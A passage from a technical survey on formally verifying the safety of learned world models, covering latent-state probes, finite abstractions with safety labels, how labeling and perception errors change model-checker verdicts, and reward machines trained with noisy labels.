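Reconstruction has a different weakness. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) points out that common image losses weight all pixels equally, so leaving out a small but important object barely increases the loss. A 4-by-4-pixel obstacle covers 0.4 percent of a 64-by-64 image. *TaskSense* (2026) describes substantial drops in performance when the relevant objects fill only a small part of the image or the scene is cluttered. The reconstruction-trained encoder in the earlier experiment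 kept the corner patch perfectly, but that patch covered 6 percent of a simple image.

### Physical quantities that latent states keep

Other experiments found that trained models keep some physical quantities well. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a small JEPA from images with only a prediction loss and a term that keeps the latent states spread out. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) independently reproduced this work in a simulated two-room environment and found that a linear probe recovered the agent's position with a correlation of 0.998. Another probe recovered most of the action taken between two moments from their latent states.

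*Feedback World Model Enables Precise Guidance of Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports similar results for simulated robot arms. In one task, probes located an object to within about 30 millimeters and were about as accurate on predicted latent states as on encoded ones. However, probes did equally well on features from a standard image network trained on ordinary photographs, so the accuracy isn't evidence that world-model training added the information. An error of 30 millimeters is also too large to tell whether a gripper is touching a glass.

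Recovering one quantity well from a model's latent states doesn't mean others can be recovered too. In *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (2026), probes on a prediction-trained model recovered a robot arm's joint angles with a correlation of 0.71, but its gripper's rotation with a correlation of at most 0.11. Training the model to match physical measurements raised the rotation correlation to 0.98. *Frozen in a Frame* (2026) notes that position probes score well whether or not velocity can be recovered. A contact detector might work without velocity, but a filter needs it to determine whether a moving ball can still stop.

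A controller can fail even when the latent state contains the information it needs. Toso and colleagues trained a world model of a cartpole by prediction and found that a standard linear controller using its latent state failed in all ten trials, while a planner that searched over action sequences with the same model succeeded in all ten. The latent state held enough information to balance the pole, but the model's local approximation was too poor for the linear controller.

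*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) found a similar mismatch in the two-room environment. A linear probe on the frozen latent state explained 99 percent of the variation in position, but the distance between two latent states stopped growing once the physical distance passed about 80 units and shrank slightly beyond 120. When the planner minimized squared latent distance, it reached 26 percent of distant goals. When it used the distance between decoded positions instead, it reached 88 percent, without any retraining of the world model. The same mismatch could affect predicates that AnySafe or Embedding Temporal Logic defines by similarity to an example image. A distance threshold might miss a hazard that a trained probe could detect in the same latent state.

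## How can labels survive compression into a finite model?

A learned encoder produces vectors of real numbers, but a model checker that examines every possible run needs a finite list of states. Engineers get one by dividing the latent space into cells, or by training an encoder whose output is a short string of bits. They then give each cell or bit string a label and a set of transitions to form an abstraction of the world model.

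Each cell stands for many latent states, so it can contain both safe and unsafe states even if no single fiber (the set of states encoded as the same latent state) does. Splitting the cell into smaller cells can then separate the safe states from the unsafe ones. Splitting cannot separate safe and unsafe states that belong to the same fiber.

### Three ways to label a mixed cell

Mixed cells, which contain both safe and unsafe states, arise easily when the abstraction ignores safety. *Learning Discrete State Abstractions With Deep Variational Inference* (Biza, Platt and colleagues, 2020) groups states that lead to similar future rewards and change in similar ways under each action. One of its test environments is a grid of 30 rows and 3 columns that rewards the agent only in the right-hand column. The row doesn't affect the reward, so three cells are enough, one for each column. If one square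 in the left-hand column were a hazard that affected neither reward nor movement, the cell for that column would contain 29 safe squares and one unsafe square.

Suppose engineers sample 100 physical states that fall in one cell and find 97 safe and 3 unsafe. A majority vote labels the cell safe and misses the three hazards, so a proof of $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$ on the abstraction no longer covers real runs through those states.

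Labeling the cell unsafe if any of its samples is unsafe removes the three missed hazards and creates 97 false alarms. If the cell lies across the only corridor to the goal, the model checker will find no safe route.

Engineers can also label the cell "unknown". A proof of safety must still treat it as possibly unsafe, so the corridor remains closed. But the model checker can now distinguish a route that certainly fails from one it can't decide, and engineers know which cells to split.

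The any-unsafe rule works only if the sample happens to include a hazard. If a share $p$ of the states in a cell is unsafe, $n$ independent samples contain no unsafe state with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest share that is still compatible with a clean sample at 95 percent confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

One hundred safe samples therefore limit the unsafe share of a cell only to about 3 percent. A cell in which 3 percent of states are unsafe yields 100 safe samples about once in 21 attempts, since $0.97^{100} \approx 0.048$. In an abstraction with 10,000 such cells, the rule would label about 475 of them safe. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 safe samples per cell. Even then, the limit applies only to states drawn in the same way as the samples, and a new controller may visit a different part of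 the cell.

### Copying the label into the code

Delgrange and colleagues prevent mixed cells by construction. They start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning in a continuous environment with unknown dynamics. They then train a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compresses and reconstructs data, on the controller's runs. The encoder turns each state into a code of 9 to 16 bits, which gives 512 to 65,536 possible codes, few enough for existing model checkers.

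The method also learns a "distilled" controller, which chooses actions from the code, and the transition probabilities between codes. Together, the codes, transition probabilities and labels form a variational auto-encoded Markov decision process. Its guarantees apply to the distilled controller, not the original one.

To satisfy the grounding condition, which their theory assumes, Delgrange and colleagues reserve one bit of the code for each atomic proposition. The true labeling function sets these bits, and the neural network produces only the others:

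$$E(x) = \big(L(x),\ b_1(x), \dots, b_m(x)\big).$$

With a nine-bit code and the propositions "contact" and "goal", the network has $m = 7$ bits left. The latent labeling function $\bar L$ reads the first two bits. In the mixed-cell example, the contact bit puts the 97 safe states and the 3 unsafe ones into different codes even if the network gives them all the same seven bits, because the label doesn't pass through the network. Each additional proposition either takes a bit from the other features or doubles the number of codes.

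This solution requires a known labeling function that can compute the true label of every state during training. The function is also needed at every step of operation, because the distilled controller reads the whole code, including the label bits. Computing labels was easy in the experiments, whose states were short lists of quantities such as positions, angles and velocities. A robot with a camera would need a predicate detector to set the label bits, and the code would preserve the detector's mistakes along with its correct labels.

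Reserved bits also guarantee the correct label only for an encoded state. When a model checker follows the abstraction forward, the next state's label bits come from the learned transition probabilities, so an error about contact can reappear. Suppose the seven learned bits leave out the block's position in the maze, and 3 percent of the states that share a code lead to contact at the next step. The abstraction has to give every state with that code the same probability of contact.

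A code made only of label bits would satisfy the grounding condition. It would have one state for "contact" and one for "no contact", so it could not distinguish a ball about to hit the wall from a ball at rest.

### The bound on transition errors

Delgrange and colleagues measure transition errors with a loss $L_P$. For each state and action, they take the total variation distance between the true distribution of the next code and the distribution that the abstraction predicts. This distance is the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two distributions. $L_P$ is the average distance over the states and actions that occur when the distilled controller runs in the real environment.

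The bound concerns a discounted probability, in which an event that first happens after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 100 steps ahead counts as 0.37. On average over the visited states, the discounted probability of a collision in the abstraction differs from the real one by at most

$$\gamma L_P + \gamma^2 L_P + \gamma^3 L_P + \dots = \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

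Each term is the error that one more step can add. The same bound holds for the discounted probability of reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $L_P = 0.001$, the bound is $0.99 \times 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.099$. If the collision probability in the abstraction averages 0.02 over the visited states, the real one averages at most 0.119. If the transition model is wrong by one percentage point per step ($L_P = 0.01$), the bound is 0.99, which excludes almost nothing because a probability cannot exceed 1. A smaller $\gamma$ tightens the bound but shortens the period it covers. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_P = 0.01$, the bound is 0.09, but a collision 20 steps ahead has a weight of only $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$.

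An average can also hide large errors in rarely visited states. Delgrange and colleagues prove a separate bound on the difference between the true values of two states that share a code. The bound is $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of $1/\xi$ for the two states, where $\xi$ is the share of time the controller spends in each. If each share is 1 percent, the sum is 200, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ even $L_P = 0.001$ gives a useless bound of 19.8. The guarantee is weakest for states close to a hazard, where it matters most, because a good controller rarely enters them.

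Nor does a low loss show that the abstraction has kept a rare hazard. In the example with the missing block, let $q$ be the predicted probability of contact. The average distance is

$$0.97\,q + 0.03\,(1-q) = 0.03 + 0.94\,q.$$

The correct average, $q = 0.03$, gives a loss of 0.058. Predicting no contact at all gives 0.03, which is the minimum.

### Why the measured losses are large

To estimate $L_P$, Delgrange and colleagues run the distilled controller, look up the probability that the abstraction gave to each code that came next, and average one minus that probability. They aimed for an estimate accurate to 0.01 with 99.5 percent confidence, which takes about 33,400 steps according to their formula. But for $\gamma = 0.99$, an uncertainty of 0.01 in $L_P$ alone adds 0.99 to the bound. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many steps.

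In most of their experiments, the estimated loss was between 0.2 and 0.6. They did not expect it to reach zero, because a finite code is always coarser than a continuous state. Suppose a ball rolls steadily through a row of cells and needs four steps to cross each one. Given only its current cell, the ball has a three-in-four chance of staying there on the next step, although its motion involves no randomness. An abstraction with exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.375. Always predicting that the ball stays lowers the loss to 0.25, and no transition model on these cells can do better. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of 0.25 gives a bound of about 25.

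Delgrange and colleagues point out that their estimate can exceed the true loss. If the next code is equally likely to be either of two codes, a perfect transition model has a loss of zero but an estimate of 0.5. In a deterministic environment this excess disappears, because the true distribution gives the next code a probability of 1. The standard cartpole simulator is random only in its starting positions, so the estimate for it should be close to the true loss.

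### The Wasserstein version and later work

The variational method was also hard to train. The encoder tended to map all states to very few codes, and with ordinary sampling of the training data, the cartpole model collapsed to two codes. The training objective contained only a substitute for the transition loss $L_P$, so reducing the objective did not guarantee a smaller $L_P$. *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) replaced this objective with one that includes $L_P$ itself and is based on the Wasserstein distance, the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another. With the new objective, the encoder did not collapse, distillation was up to ten times faster, and the losses were similar to or lower than those of the older method.

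The Wasserstein version also corrects an error in how the variational method predicted label bits. The variational method predicted each bit of the next code independently. In an example where one bit means "goal" and another means "unsafe", the system moves from the starting state to a goal state with probability 1/2 and to an unsafe state with probability 1/2. A model that treats the two bits as independent gives a probability of 1/4 to codes in which both are 1, although no such state exists. The Wasserstein version predicts each bit from the bits before it, so it can learn that the two are never both 1.

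Delgrange and colleagues then computed the discounted probability of failure in five simulated environments, where failure meant entering an unsafe state or not reaching the goal. The bound in the table is $\gamma L_P/(1-\gamma)$, calculated from their estimated losses with $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Environment | Codes | Estimated loss | Bound | Failure probability in the abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
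| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

The failure probabilities are correct for the abstractions, but all five bounds are far above 1 and so don't guarantee anything about the failure probabilities in the real environments. The distilled controllers performed about as well as the originals in those environments, which is evidence that the codes keep useful information but not proof of safety.

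Two later papers extend the method. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) introduces a procedure that learns the controller and the finite model together, so there is no finished controller to distill. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) covers environments in which the agent observes only part of the state. The agent keeps a probability distribution over latent states and updates it with each observation. Training requires access to the true state, which a simulator or additional laboratory sensors can supply. The guarantees concern expected reward, and the model has no labeling function, so a safety predicate would still have to be added.

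### Labeling only the cells that are certain

Reed and colleagues keep every transition that might be possible, rather than using transition probabilities, and they leave a cell unlabeled if the physical states it represents may not all share the same label. They consider a system that moves by an unknown deterministic rule, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k)$, with its controller included in $f$. Engineers have recorded examples of consecutive states and know which regions of the physical state space are the goal and the obstacles. An encoder compresses the state to two numbers.

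After compression, the current latent state may no longer determine the next one. Reed and colleagues give the example of a system with

$$x' = x + y, \qquad y' = 0.1x - y,$$

and an encoder that keeps only the sum $z = x + y$. The next latent state is then $z' = 1.1x$. The physical states $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both have $z = 1$, but the next latent state is 1.1 for $(1,0)$ and 0 for $(0,1)$.

Their model therefore predicts a set of next latent states. It is a Gaussian process, a regression method that comes with error bounds, and it has an extra input for whatever the encoder dropped. Varying this input over its full range gives the set. The abstraction includes a transition from one cell to another whenever the set predicted from the first cell, widened by the error bound, reaches the second.

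An ordinary neural network encoder can fold its input, so that regions far apart in physical space have the same latent values. To prevent this, Reed and colleagues require every output of the encoder to be a convex function of its input, meaning that its graph never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. They also require strictly increasing activation functions and full-rank weight matrices. With these restrictions, every fiber is connected, and so is every set of possible next latent states if $f$ is continuous.

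One method locates an obstacle in the latent space by sampling points from the obstacle, encoding them and drawing the smallest convex shape that contains the encodings. It then expands the shape by a small distance $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expanded shape contains the encoding of every point in the obstacle. This guarantee is stronger than the $3/n$ rule, which allows a small share of exceptions. It is possible because the encoder can stretch distances only by a limited amount, so an unsampled point's encoding can't be far from that of a nearby sampled point.

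The expanded shape is an outer approximation, so cells outside it contain no encoded obstacle states, though cells inside it may also contain safe states. For the goal, the method needs an inner approximation, a latent region that only goal states can map to. Reed and colleagues construct it by computing outer approximations of everything outside the goal and removing them.

Suppose the latent space is a line, goal states encode to values from 0 to 2, and all other states encode to values from 1.5 to 6. Cells below 1.5 get the label "goal", and cells above 2 get the label "not-goal". Cells between 1.5 and 2 get neither label, since both kinds of state can encode to values in that range.

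"Goal" and "not-goal" are separate atomic propositions here, so the absence of one doesn't imply the other. With this construction, Reed and colleagues prove a conservative-labeling lemma. For every cell $c$ and every physical state $x$ that the encoder maps into it,

$$\bar L(c) \subseteq L(x)$$

with high confidence. Every label of the cell is true of every state in it, though the cell may lack some labels that are true.

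The model checker needs a formula that missing labels can't make true by accident. Reed and colleagues first rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only directly in front of atomic propositions. They then replace each negated proposition with its separate counterpart. If "clear" is the counterpart of "contact", the rule $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$ becomes $\mathcal{G}\,\text{clear}$. A cell with neither label would have passed under the original formula because it lacks "contact", but it now counts as a violation because it lacks "clear".

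The rewritten formula contains no negation, so removing labels from a trace can make the formula false but never true. For every real run, the abstraction has a path through the same cells, and the labels on that path are a subset of the true ones. So if the formula holds on every path from a cell, it holds for every real run that starts there. Unlike a safety score that never exceeds the true safety, these labels also rule out a false proof that the robot reaches its goal.

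### Results up to 26 dimensions

Reed and colleagues tested the simpler task of reaching a goal while avoiding obstacles. They compressed every system to two dimensions and stated a confidence of at least 99.99 percent. The model checker sorted the cells into those from which every run succeeds, those from which no run can succeed, and those it could not decide. The table gives averages over five trials.

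| Physical system | Share of latent area verified | Time to build the abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dimensions, no obstacle | 99.999% | 8 minutes |
| 6 dimensions, no obstacle | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6 dimensions, one obstacle | 47% | 70 minutes |
| 26 dimensions, several obstacles | 48% | 104 minutes |

For comparison, they also built an abstraction directly in the six-dimensional space. After 51 minutes, it had verified arrival at the goal only for states already in the goal. Slow movement was part of the problem. If a state may still be in the same cell after one step, the abstraction includes a transition from the cell to itself, and the model checker must allow for a run that never leaves. In the three-dimensional system, the encoder combined slow and fast coordinates, so states eventually left every cell.

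The outer approximations cause false alarms, so only the method's positive verdicts are proofs about the real system. In the six-dimensional system with an obstacle, Reed and colleagues started runs from cells where success was supposedly impossible. About 40 percent of these runs hit the obstacle, and the rest reached the goal safely.

The 26-dimensional system is a simulated robot that must cross a space with obstacles. Its state is a two-dimensional position and 24 distance readings from a laser-like sensor, and a neural network controls it using the readings and the direction to the goal. Near one obstacle, Reed and colleagues found a safe run and an unsafe run that started in the same cell, so neither a positive nor a negative verdict for that cell could be right for both. They refined the abstraction ten times by splitting undecided cells next to decided ones, which took most of the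 computing time. The verified 48 percent is a share of the latent area and may differ from the share of positions in the room.

The proofs depend on assumptions about the learned dynamics. The Gaussian process bounds require a smooth function, enough data and a known limit on the function's complexity. The distance readings in the 26-dimensional system jump when an obstacle comes into view, so its dynamics aren't continuous. Reed and colleagues cover each jump with a connected set that includes the values in between, which leaves more cells undecided. The method also assumes the system has no random disturbances. It verifies existing controllers but doesn't design them.

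The restriction to convex encoders limits what the latent space can represent. The method also requires a fully observed state and regions that are convex or that engineers can divide into convex pieces. The robot's 26 numbers include its exact position, so the encoder always receives the information that determines a collision. With a camera alone, engineers would have to define "contact" as a region in the space of images, which is not convex. Averaging two pictures of the ball touching the wall in different places gives an image with two faint balls, which doesn't show any real state.

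## What does a wrong label do to a model checker's verdict?

A model checker can't detect a wrong label. A single wrong label can reverse the verdict or leave it unchanged, depending on the state and the formula. A four-state model is small enough to work through by hand.

The ball starts in state A. It moves to state B with probability 0.9 and straight to the goal with probability 0.1. From B it hits the block with probability 0.2, which puts it in the state "contact", and otherwise it reaches the goal. After a contact it rolls on to the goal, where it stays. To find the probability of ever touching anything, the model checker works backward. The probability is 1 from the contact state and 0 from the goal, so

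$$p_B = 0.2\cdot 1 + 0.8\cdot 0 = 0.2, \qquad p_A = 0.9\,p_B + 0.1\cdot 0 = 0.18.$$

The correct probability of contact is 0.18. If the contact state lacks its label, no state in the model counts as contact and the model checker returns 0. If the contact state is labeled correctly but B is wrongly labeled as contact too, every run through B counts as a contact and the model checker returns 0.9. The transition probabilities are correct in both cases.

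A yes-or-no check is even more fragile. Some runs hit the block, so the correct answer to "does every run avoid contact?" is no, but the checker returns yes if the label is missing from that one state.

### How far the verdict can move

Let $M$ be the set of states whose labels are wrong about some proposition in the formula $\varphi$. Write $P_L(\varphi)$ for the verdict with the true labels and $P_{\bar L}(\varphi)$ for the verdict with the learned ones, both computed on the same transitions. A run that never enters $M$ has the same trace under both labelings, as far as $\varphi$ is concerned, so $\varphi$ has the same truth value under both. Only runs that enter $M$ can make the verdicts differ, and therefore

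$$\big|P_L(\varphi) - P_{\bar L}(\varphi)\big| \le P(\text{the run visits } M).$$

The proof assumes only that the trace determines whether $\varphi$ holds on a run. The bound therefore covers every LTL formula, however deeply nested. If the model leaves the choice of actions open, the bound holds separately for each controller.

| Label error | Verdict on contact | Shift | Chance of visiting the mislabeled state |
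|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Contact state labeled safe | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B labeled "contact" | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.9 |
| Goal labeled "contact" | 1 | 0.82 | 1 |

The bound is exact for the missed hazard. It is loose for the two false alarms because some runs through the mislabeled state include a real contact, so the wrong label doesn't change their truth value.

Engineers rarely know $M$, but they can estimate how often runs visit it. They record real runs under the controller they intend to use, establish the true labels, and count the runs that contain at least one wrong label. If 300 runs contain no errors, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of about 1 percent on the probability that a run visits $M$, at 95 percent confidence.

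Per-frame accuracy is a poor substitute for this count. Suppose the robot has an independent 0.1 percent chance of entering a mislabeled state at each step. The chance of at least one visit in $T$ steps is then $1 - 0.999^T$, which is 9.5 percent for 100 steps, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000. If the formula has no time limit and the system keeps returning to all its states, this probability is 1, so the bound rules nothing out.

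Labeling errors weaken the bound less when they cluster in the same runs. The probability that a run visits a mislabeled state equals the expected number of mislabeled steps per run divided by the average number in runs that have any. If 0.1 percent of steps are mislabeled, a 1,000-step run has one mislabeled step on average. If a robot that enters a mislabeled region spends an average of 20 steps there, only 5 percent of runs enter one.

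### Which errors give false assurance

The bound treats both directions of error alike, but an overly pessimistic verdict is less dangerous than a false assurance of safety. A proposition's polarity in the formula determines which labeling errors can cause which kind of wrong verdict. Polarity is positive where an even number of negations apply to the proposition and negative where the number is odd, with the left side of "if … then" counting as one negation. Adding a proposition that occurs only positively to a trace, or removing one that occurs only negatively, can never turn a true formula false.

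In $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$, "contact" appears under a negation, so a missed hazard, which removes "contact" from the trace, can only make the formula look true, and a false alarm can only make it look false. In the four-state model, the missed hazard raised the computed probability of a contact-free run from 0.82 to 1, and the false alarm on B lowered it to 0.1.

The rule "every alarm is followed by a stop" behaves differently:

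$$\mathcal{G}\,(\text{alarm} \rightarrow \mathcal{F}\,\text{stopped}).$$

In the formula "every alarm is followed by a stop", "alarm" is negative and "stopped" is positive. Suppose the alarm sounds and the robot never stops. The checker will wrongly find that the formula holds if the detector misses the alarm, or if it catches the alarm but later labels a slowly rolling robot "stopped". A detector that reports a proposition in uncertain cases therefore makes a false pass less likely when the proposition is "alarm" but more likely when it is "stopped", so engineers have to choose the threshold for each proposition based on the formula.

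Some formulas use the same proposition as both a condition and a requirement. For example, "Once the gripper holds the glass, it keeps holding it until the glass is on the table" is $\mathcal{G}\,(\text{held} \rightarrow (\text{held}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{placed}))$. A detector that never reports a grip makes this formula true, and so does one that reports a grip while the glass is falling, which means no threshold on "held" is safe for this rule.

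Polarity also sharpens the visit bound. Call an error dangerous for $\varphi$ if it adds a positive proposition or removes a negative one. On a run without dangerous errors, the remaining errors can only make $\varphi$ look false, so if $\varphi$ holds on the learned labels, it holds on the true ones. This gives

$$P_L(\varphi) \ge P_{\bar L}(\varphi) - P(\text{the run visits a state with a dangerous error}).$$

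For $\mathcal{G}\,\neg\text{contact}$, engineers need to bound only the visits to missed hazards.

### Leaving a label open

When a detector's confidence about a state is low, it can label the state unknown instead of true or false. Arora and Rao (2017), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Incomplete Models*, showed how to check a model with such gaps. They were considering software in which some modules are unfinished or of unknown correctness. Each proposition in each state is true, false or unknown, and a formula must hold with probability at least $\theta$.

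Their method runs an ordinary model checker at most twice. It first gives every negated proposition a new name, as Reed and colleagues did when they kept uncertain cells unlabeled. The first run then treats every unknown as false. If the requirement still holds, the verdict is "yes". If not, a second run treats every unknown as true. If the requirement still fails, the verdict is "no"; otherwise it is "unknown".

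Suppose the detector can't determine whether the ball is clear of obstacles in state B, and the formula is $\text{clear}\;\mathcal{U}\;\text{goal}$. The first run counts only the direct path from A to the goal, which has probability 0.1. The second run also counts the safe paths through B, for a total of 0.82. The verdict is therefore yes for a required probability of 0.05, no for 0.9 and unknown for 0.5. An engineer who gets "unknown" can see that B is the state to investigate.

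If the known labels are correct, a yes from this procedure holds however the unknown labels are filled in. A detector that is confidently wrong about the contact state still produces a false yes. The method therefore requires identifying where the detector might be wrong, instead of requiring it to be right everywhere.

The model checker can also return "unknown" when the missing labels make no difference. B is either clear or not, so "clear or not clear" is true whichever label is right. But if "clear" and "not clear" have separate names, the first run treats both as false and the second treats both as true, so the verdict is "unknown". *Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (2018) distinguishes this three-valued semantics from a "thorough" one, under which a verdict is unknown only if different ways of filling in the labels lead to different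 answers. Thorough checking generally takes more computation.

### Errors that persist and errors that change

The wrong labels discussed so far are persistent, meaning that a state gets the same wrong label on every visit. A fixed classifier makes this kind of error on a fixed latent state. Other errors, such as those caused by random sensor noise, are redrawn at each step, so every step has a new chance of a wrong label even when nothing in the scene changes.

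Consider a ball at rest, touching nothing, and a detector with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. If the errors are redrawn, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 steps is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

If the detector's errors are persistent, it mislabels 1 percent of the places where the ball can come to rest. The chance of any false alarm is then 1 percent, but a ball resting in one of those places triggers a false alarm in all 100 frames. A test that counts correct frames gives this detector 99 percent, the same score as a detector whose errors are independent from frame to frame.

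For missed hazards, the advantage is reversed. Suppose spilled candy stays in view for five frames and the detector has a 0.1 probability of missing it in any one frame. If errors are redrawn independently for each frame, the detector misses the candy in all five frames once in 100,000 cases, but if errors persist, it does so once in 10. Another frame helps only if the detector's result could change, and consecutive camera frames are often nearly identical.

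The two kinds need different models. For a persistent error, engineers change the label of the state. For a redrawn error, they make the reported label $y$ part of the state and multiply each transition probability by the chance of that report:

$$P\big((s,y) \to (s',y')\big) = P(s' \mid s)\; C(y' \mid s'),$$

where $C(y' \mid s')$ is the probability that the detector reports $y'$ in state $s'$. In the four-state model, the ball stays at the goal forever. With a redrawn false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the detector will report a contact there sooner or later, so the probability of ever reporting one is 1. Requiring three reports in a row keeps the chance of a spurious contact below 1 in 10,000 over 100 steps, but this calculation, too, assumes independent errors.

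### When the robot acts on the label

A wrong label in a verified model misleads whoever relies on the verdict but doesn't change the robot's behavior, whereas a perception error in a running system does. For example, a car that brakes only when its detector reports a pedestrian will drive on if the detector misses one. In that case, the formula should use the true labels, and the transition probabilities should account for the perception errors.

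Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced a way to put them there. They start from the confusion matrix, a standard summary of a classifier's test results, whose entry $C(y, x)$ is the share of objects of true class $x$ that the classifier reports as $y$. The controller $K$ takes each report as fact and moves the car from state $s$ to state $K(s,y)$. Adding up the reports that lead to the same next state gives a Markov chain:

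$$P(s, s') = \sum_{y\,:\,K(s,y)=s'} C(y, x).$$

An existing model checker then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula. Badithela and colleagues prove that this equals the probability that the car with its imperfect classifier satisfies the formula, assuming that every step draws a new report from the matrix.

In the example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells past a stretch of sidewalk next to cell 57. The sidewalk holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop at cell 56 if and only if there is a pedestrian, and it must not stop earlier. It can change its speed by at most one cell per step. The car speeds up when the classifier reports "nothing" and slows to one cell per step when the classifier reports "object". When a pedestrian is present, the classifier reports "pedestrian" with probability 10/15, "object" with probability 2/15 and "nothing"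 with probability 3/15.

A car that starts at ten cells per step has to slow down at every one of its next ten steps to stop in time. For the first nine, "object" is as good as "pedestrian", since both reports make the car brake. Only the last step needs the correct label. The probability of stopping is therefore

$$\left(\frac{12}{15}\right)^{9}\cdot\frac{10}{15} \approx 0.09.$$

The paper prints 0.895, which is a misplaced decimal point. Confusing a pedestrian with an object is harmless nine times out of ten here, whereas a single report of "nothing" makes the plan fail. Counting all classification errors alike would hide this difference. Cars that start more slowly do better because they have more steps to recover from an error.

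Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision and recall for pedestrians. Higher recall made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but it came with lower precision, which made the car more likely to stop when there was no pedestrian and so break the second requirement. They conclude that maximizing recall, the usual choice for safety-critical systems, is not always the best way to satisfy a specification. This finding depends on the specification including a rule against needless stops, since higher recall was better for the pedestrian rule alone.

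The main weakness is the assumption that errors are redrawn at every step. The same person stands on the sidewalk throughout, so whatever makes the classifier misjudge them once may well do so again. If a single draw from the matrix settled the label for the whole approach, the fast car would stop with probability 10/15, or 67 percent, instead of 9 percent. Which assumption is more cautious depends on the controller. With a controller that brakes for good at the first report of a pedestrian, redrawing errors would be the more optimistic assumption, because ten redrawn reports would include at least one correct one with probability above 99.99 percent, while a persistent label would still be right only 67 percent of the time.

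### From one confusion matrix to several

A car that has to stop for one pedestrian also has to stop for a group, so missing one member of the group may not change what the car does. *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2023) therefore refined the earlier confusion matrix by defining matrices over propositions, and others that depend on the distance to the object.

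*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) applies the approach to TaxiNet, a Boeing neural network that helps guide airplanes along taxiways from camera images. The analysis uses 11,108 test samples to estimate how often the network confuses each position and heading with every other. It doesn't require examining the network's internals or modeling the camera, so the network's size doesn't affect how much computation model checking takes.

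A single matrix can average over very different conditions. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91.25 percent of bright images and 53.87 percent of dark ones. A matrix pooled from equal numbers of both would give an accuracy of about 73 percent. A Markov chain built from that matrix would in effect pick the lighting at random at each step, although a plane taxiing at night stays in the dark throughout.

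Watson and colleagues build a separate chain for each condition and combine the results. For a stretch of a given length in one condition, they compute a vector $b$ and a matrix $A$. The vector holds the probability of an error, such as straying too far from the centerline, from each starting state. The matrix holds the probabilities of ending the stretch in each of the other states. Two stretches in a row then have the error probabilities

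$$b_1 + A_1 b_2.$$

Suppose a plane starts on the centerline and has a 1 percent chance of an error in a bright stretch. If it makes no error, it ends the stretch back on the centerline and enters a dark stretch, where the chance of an error is 10 percent. The total chance of an error is $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.1 = 0.109$. Watson and colleagues also give rules that bound the error probability when the number and order of stretches aren't known in advance.

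The separate matrices make lighting, one persistent cause of error, part of the model. Within a stretch, the model still redraws the errors at every step, so a patch of glare that causes network errors for several frames in a row would need its own condition. Someone also has to think of each condition and collect a data set for it.

### Learning from noisy labels

Wrong labels also do damage when an agent learns from them. Reinforcement learning often expresses a task as a reward machine, a finite automaton that reads the labels of each step and gives a reward based on progress. A few automaton states can express a temporal rule such as "fetch the package without running a red light". Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained agents to act without access to the true labels and compared three ways of tracking the automaton's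 state.

The simplest approach treats the detector's best guess as fact. In a driving game, the agent's camera faced forward, so the agent couldn't see the traffic light when it reversed into the junction. Agents that relied on best guesses often reversed into the junction and ran the red light.

A second method keeps a probability for each automaton state and updates it after every step as if each label were independent evidence, even when the same error persists from step to step. In a mining game, the agent gives one cell a 0.3 chance of holding gold. After one dig, the computed probability of having found gold is 0.3. After two it is 0.51, and after $k$ it is $1 - 0.7^k$. The true probability stays at 0.3, because digging again doesn't change whether the cell holds gold. The agent learned to dig in the same place repeatedly. In a cleaning game, it often waited in the hallway while its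 estimate of the probability that the kitchen was clean gradually rose.

The third method trains a network to predict the automaton's state from the whole history, which lets it learn which errors repeat. An agent using it performed almost as well as one given the true labels in all four test environments. But the network needs true automaton states for training, and Li and colleagues supplied them for 2,000 episodes per environment in most of the tests. They caution that data on rare transitions may be too scarce, and in a safety task the transition into failure should be rare.

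Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, start from the detector's report and compute how likely the event is. In their office game, 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor is right 99 percent of the time whether or not there is one. When it reports coffee, the probability that coffee is there is

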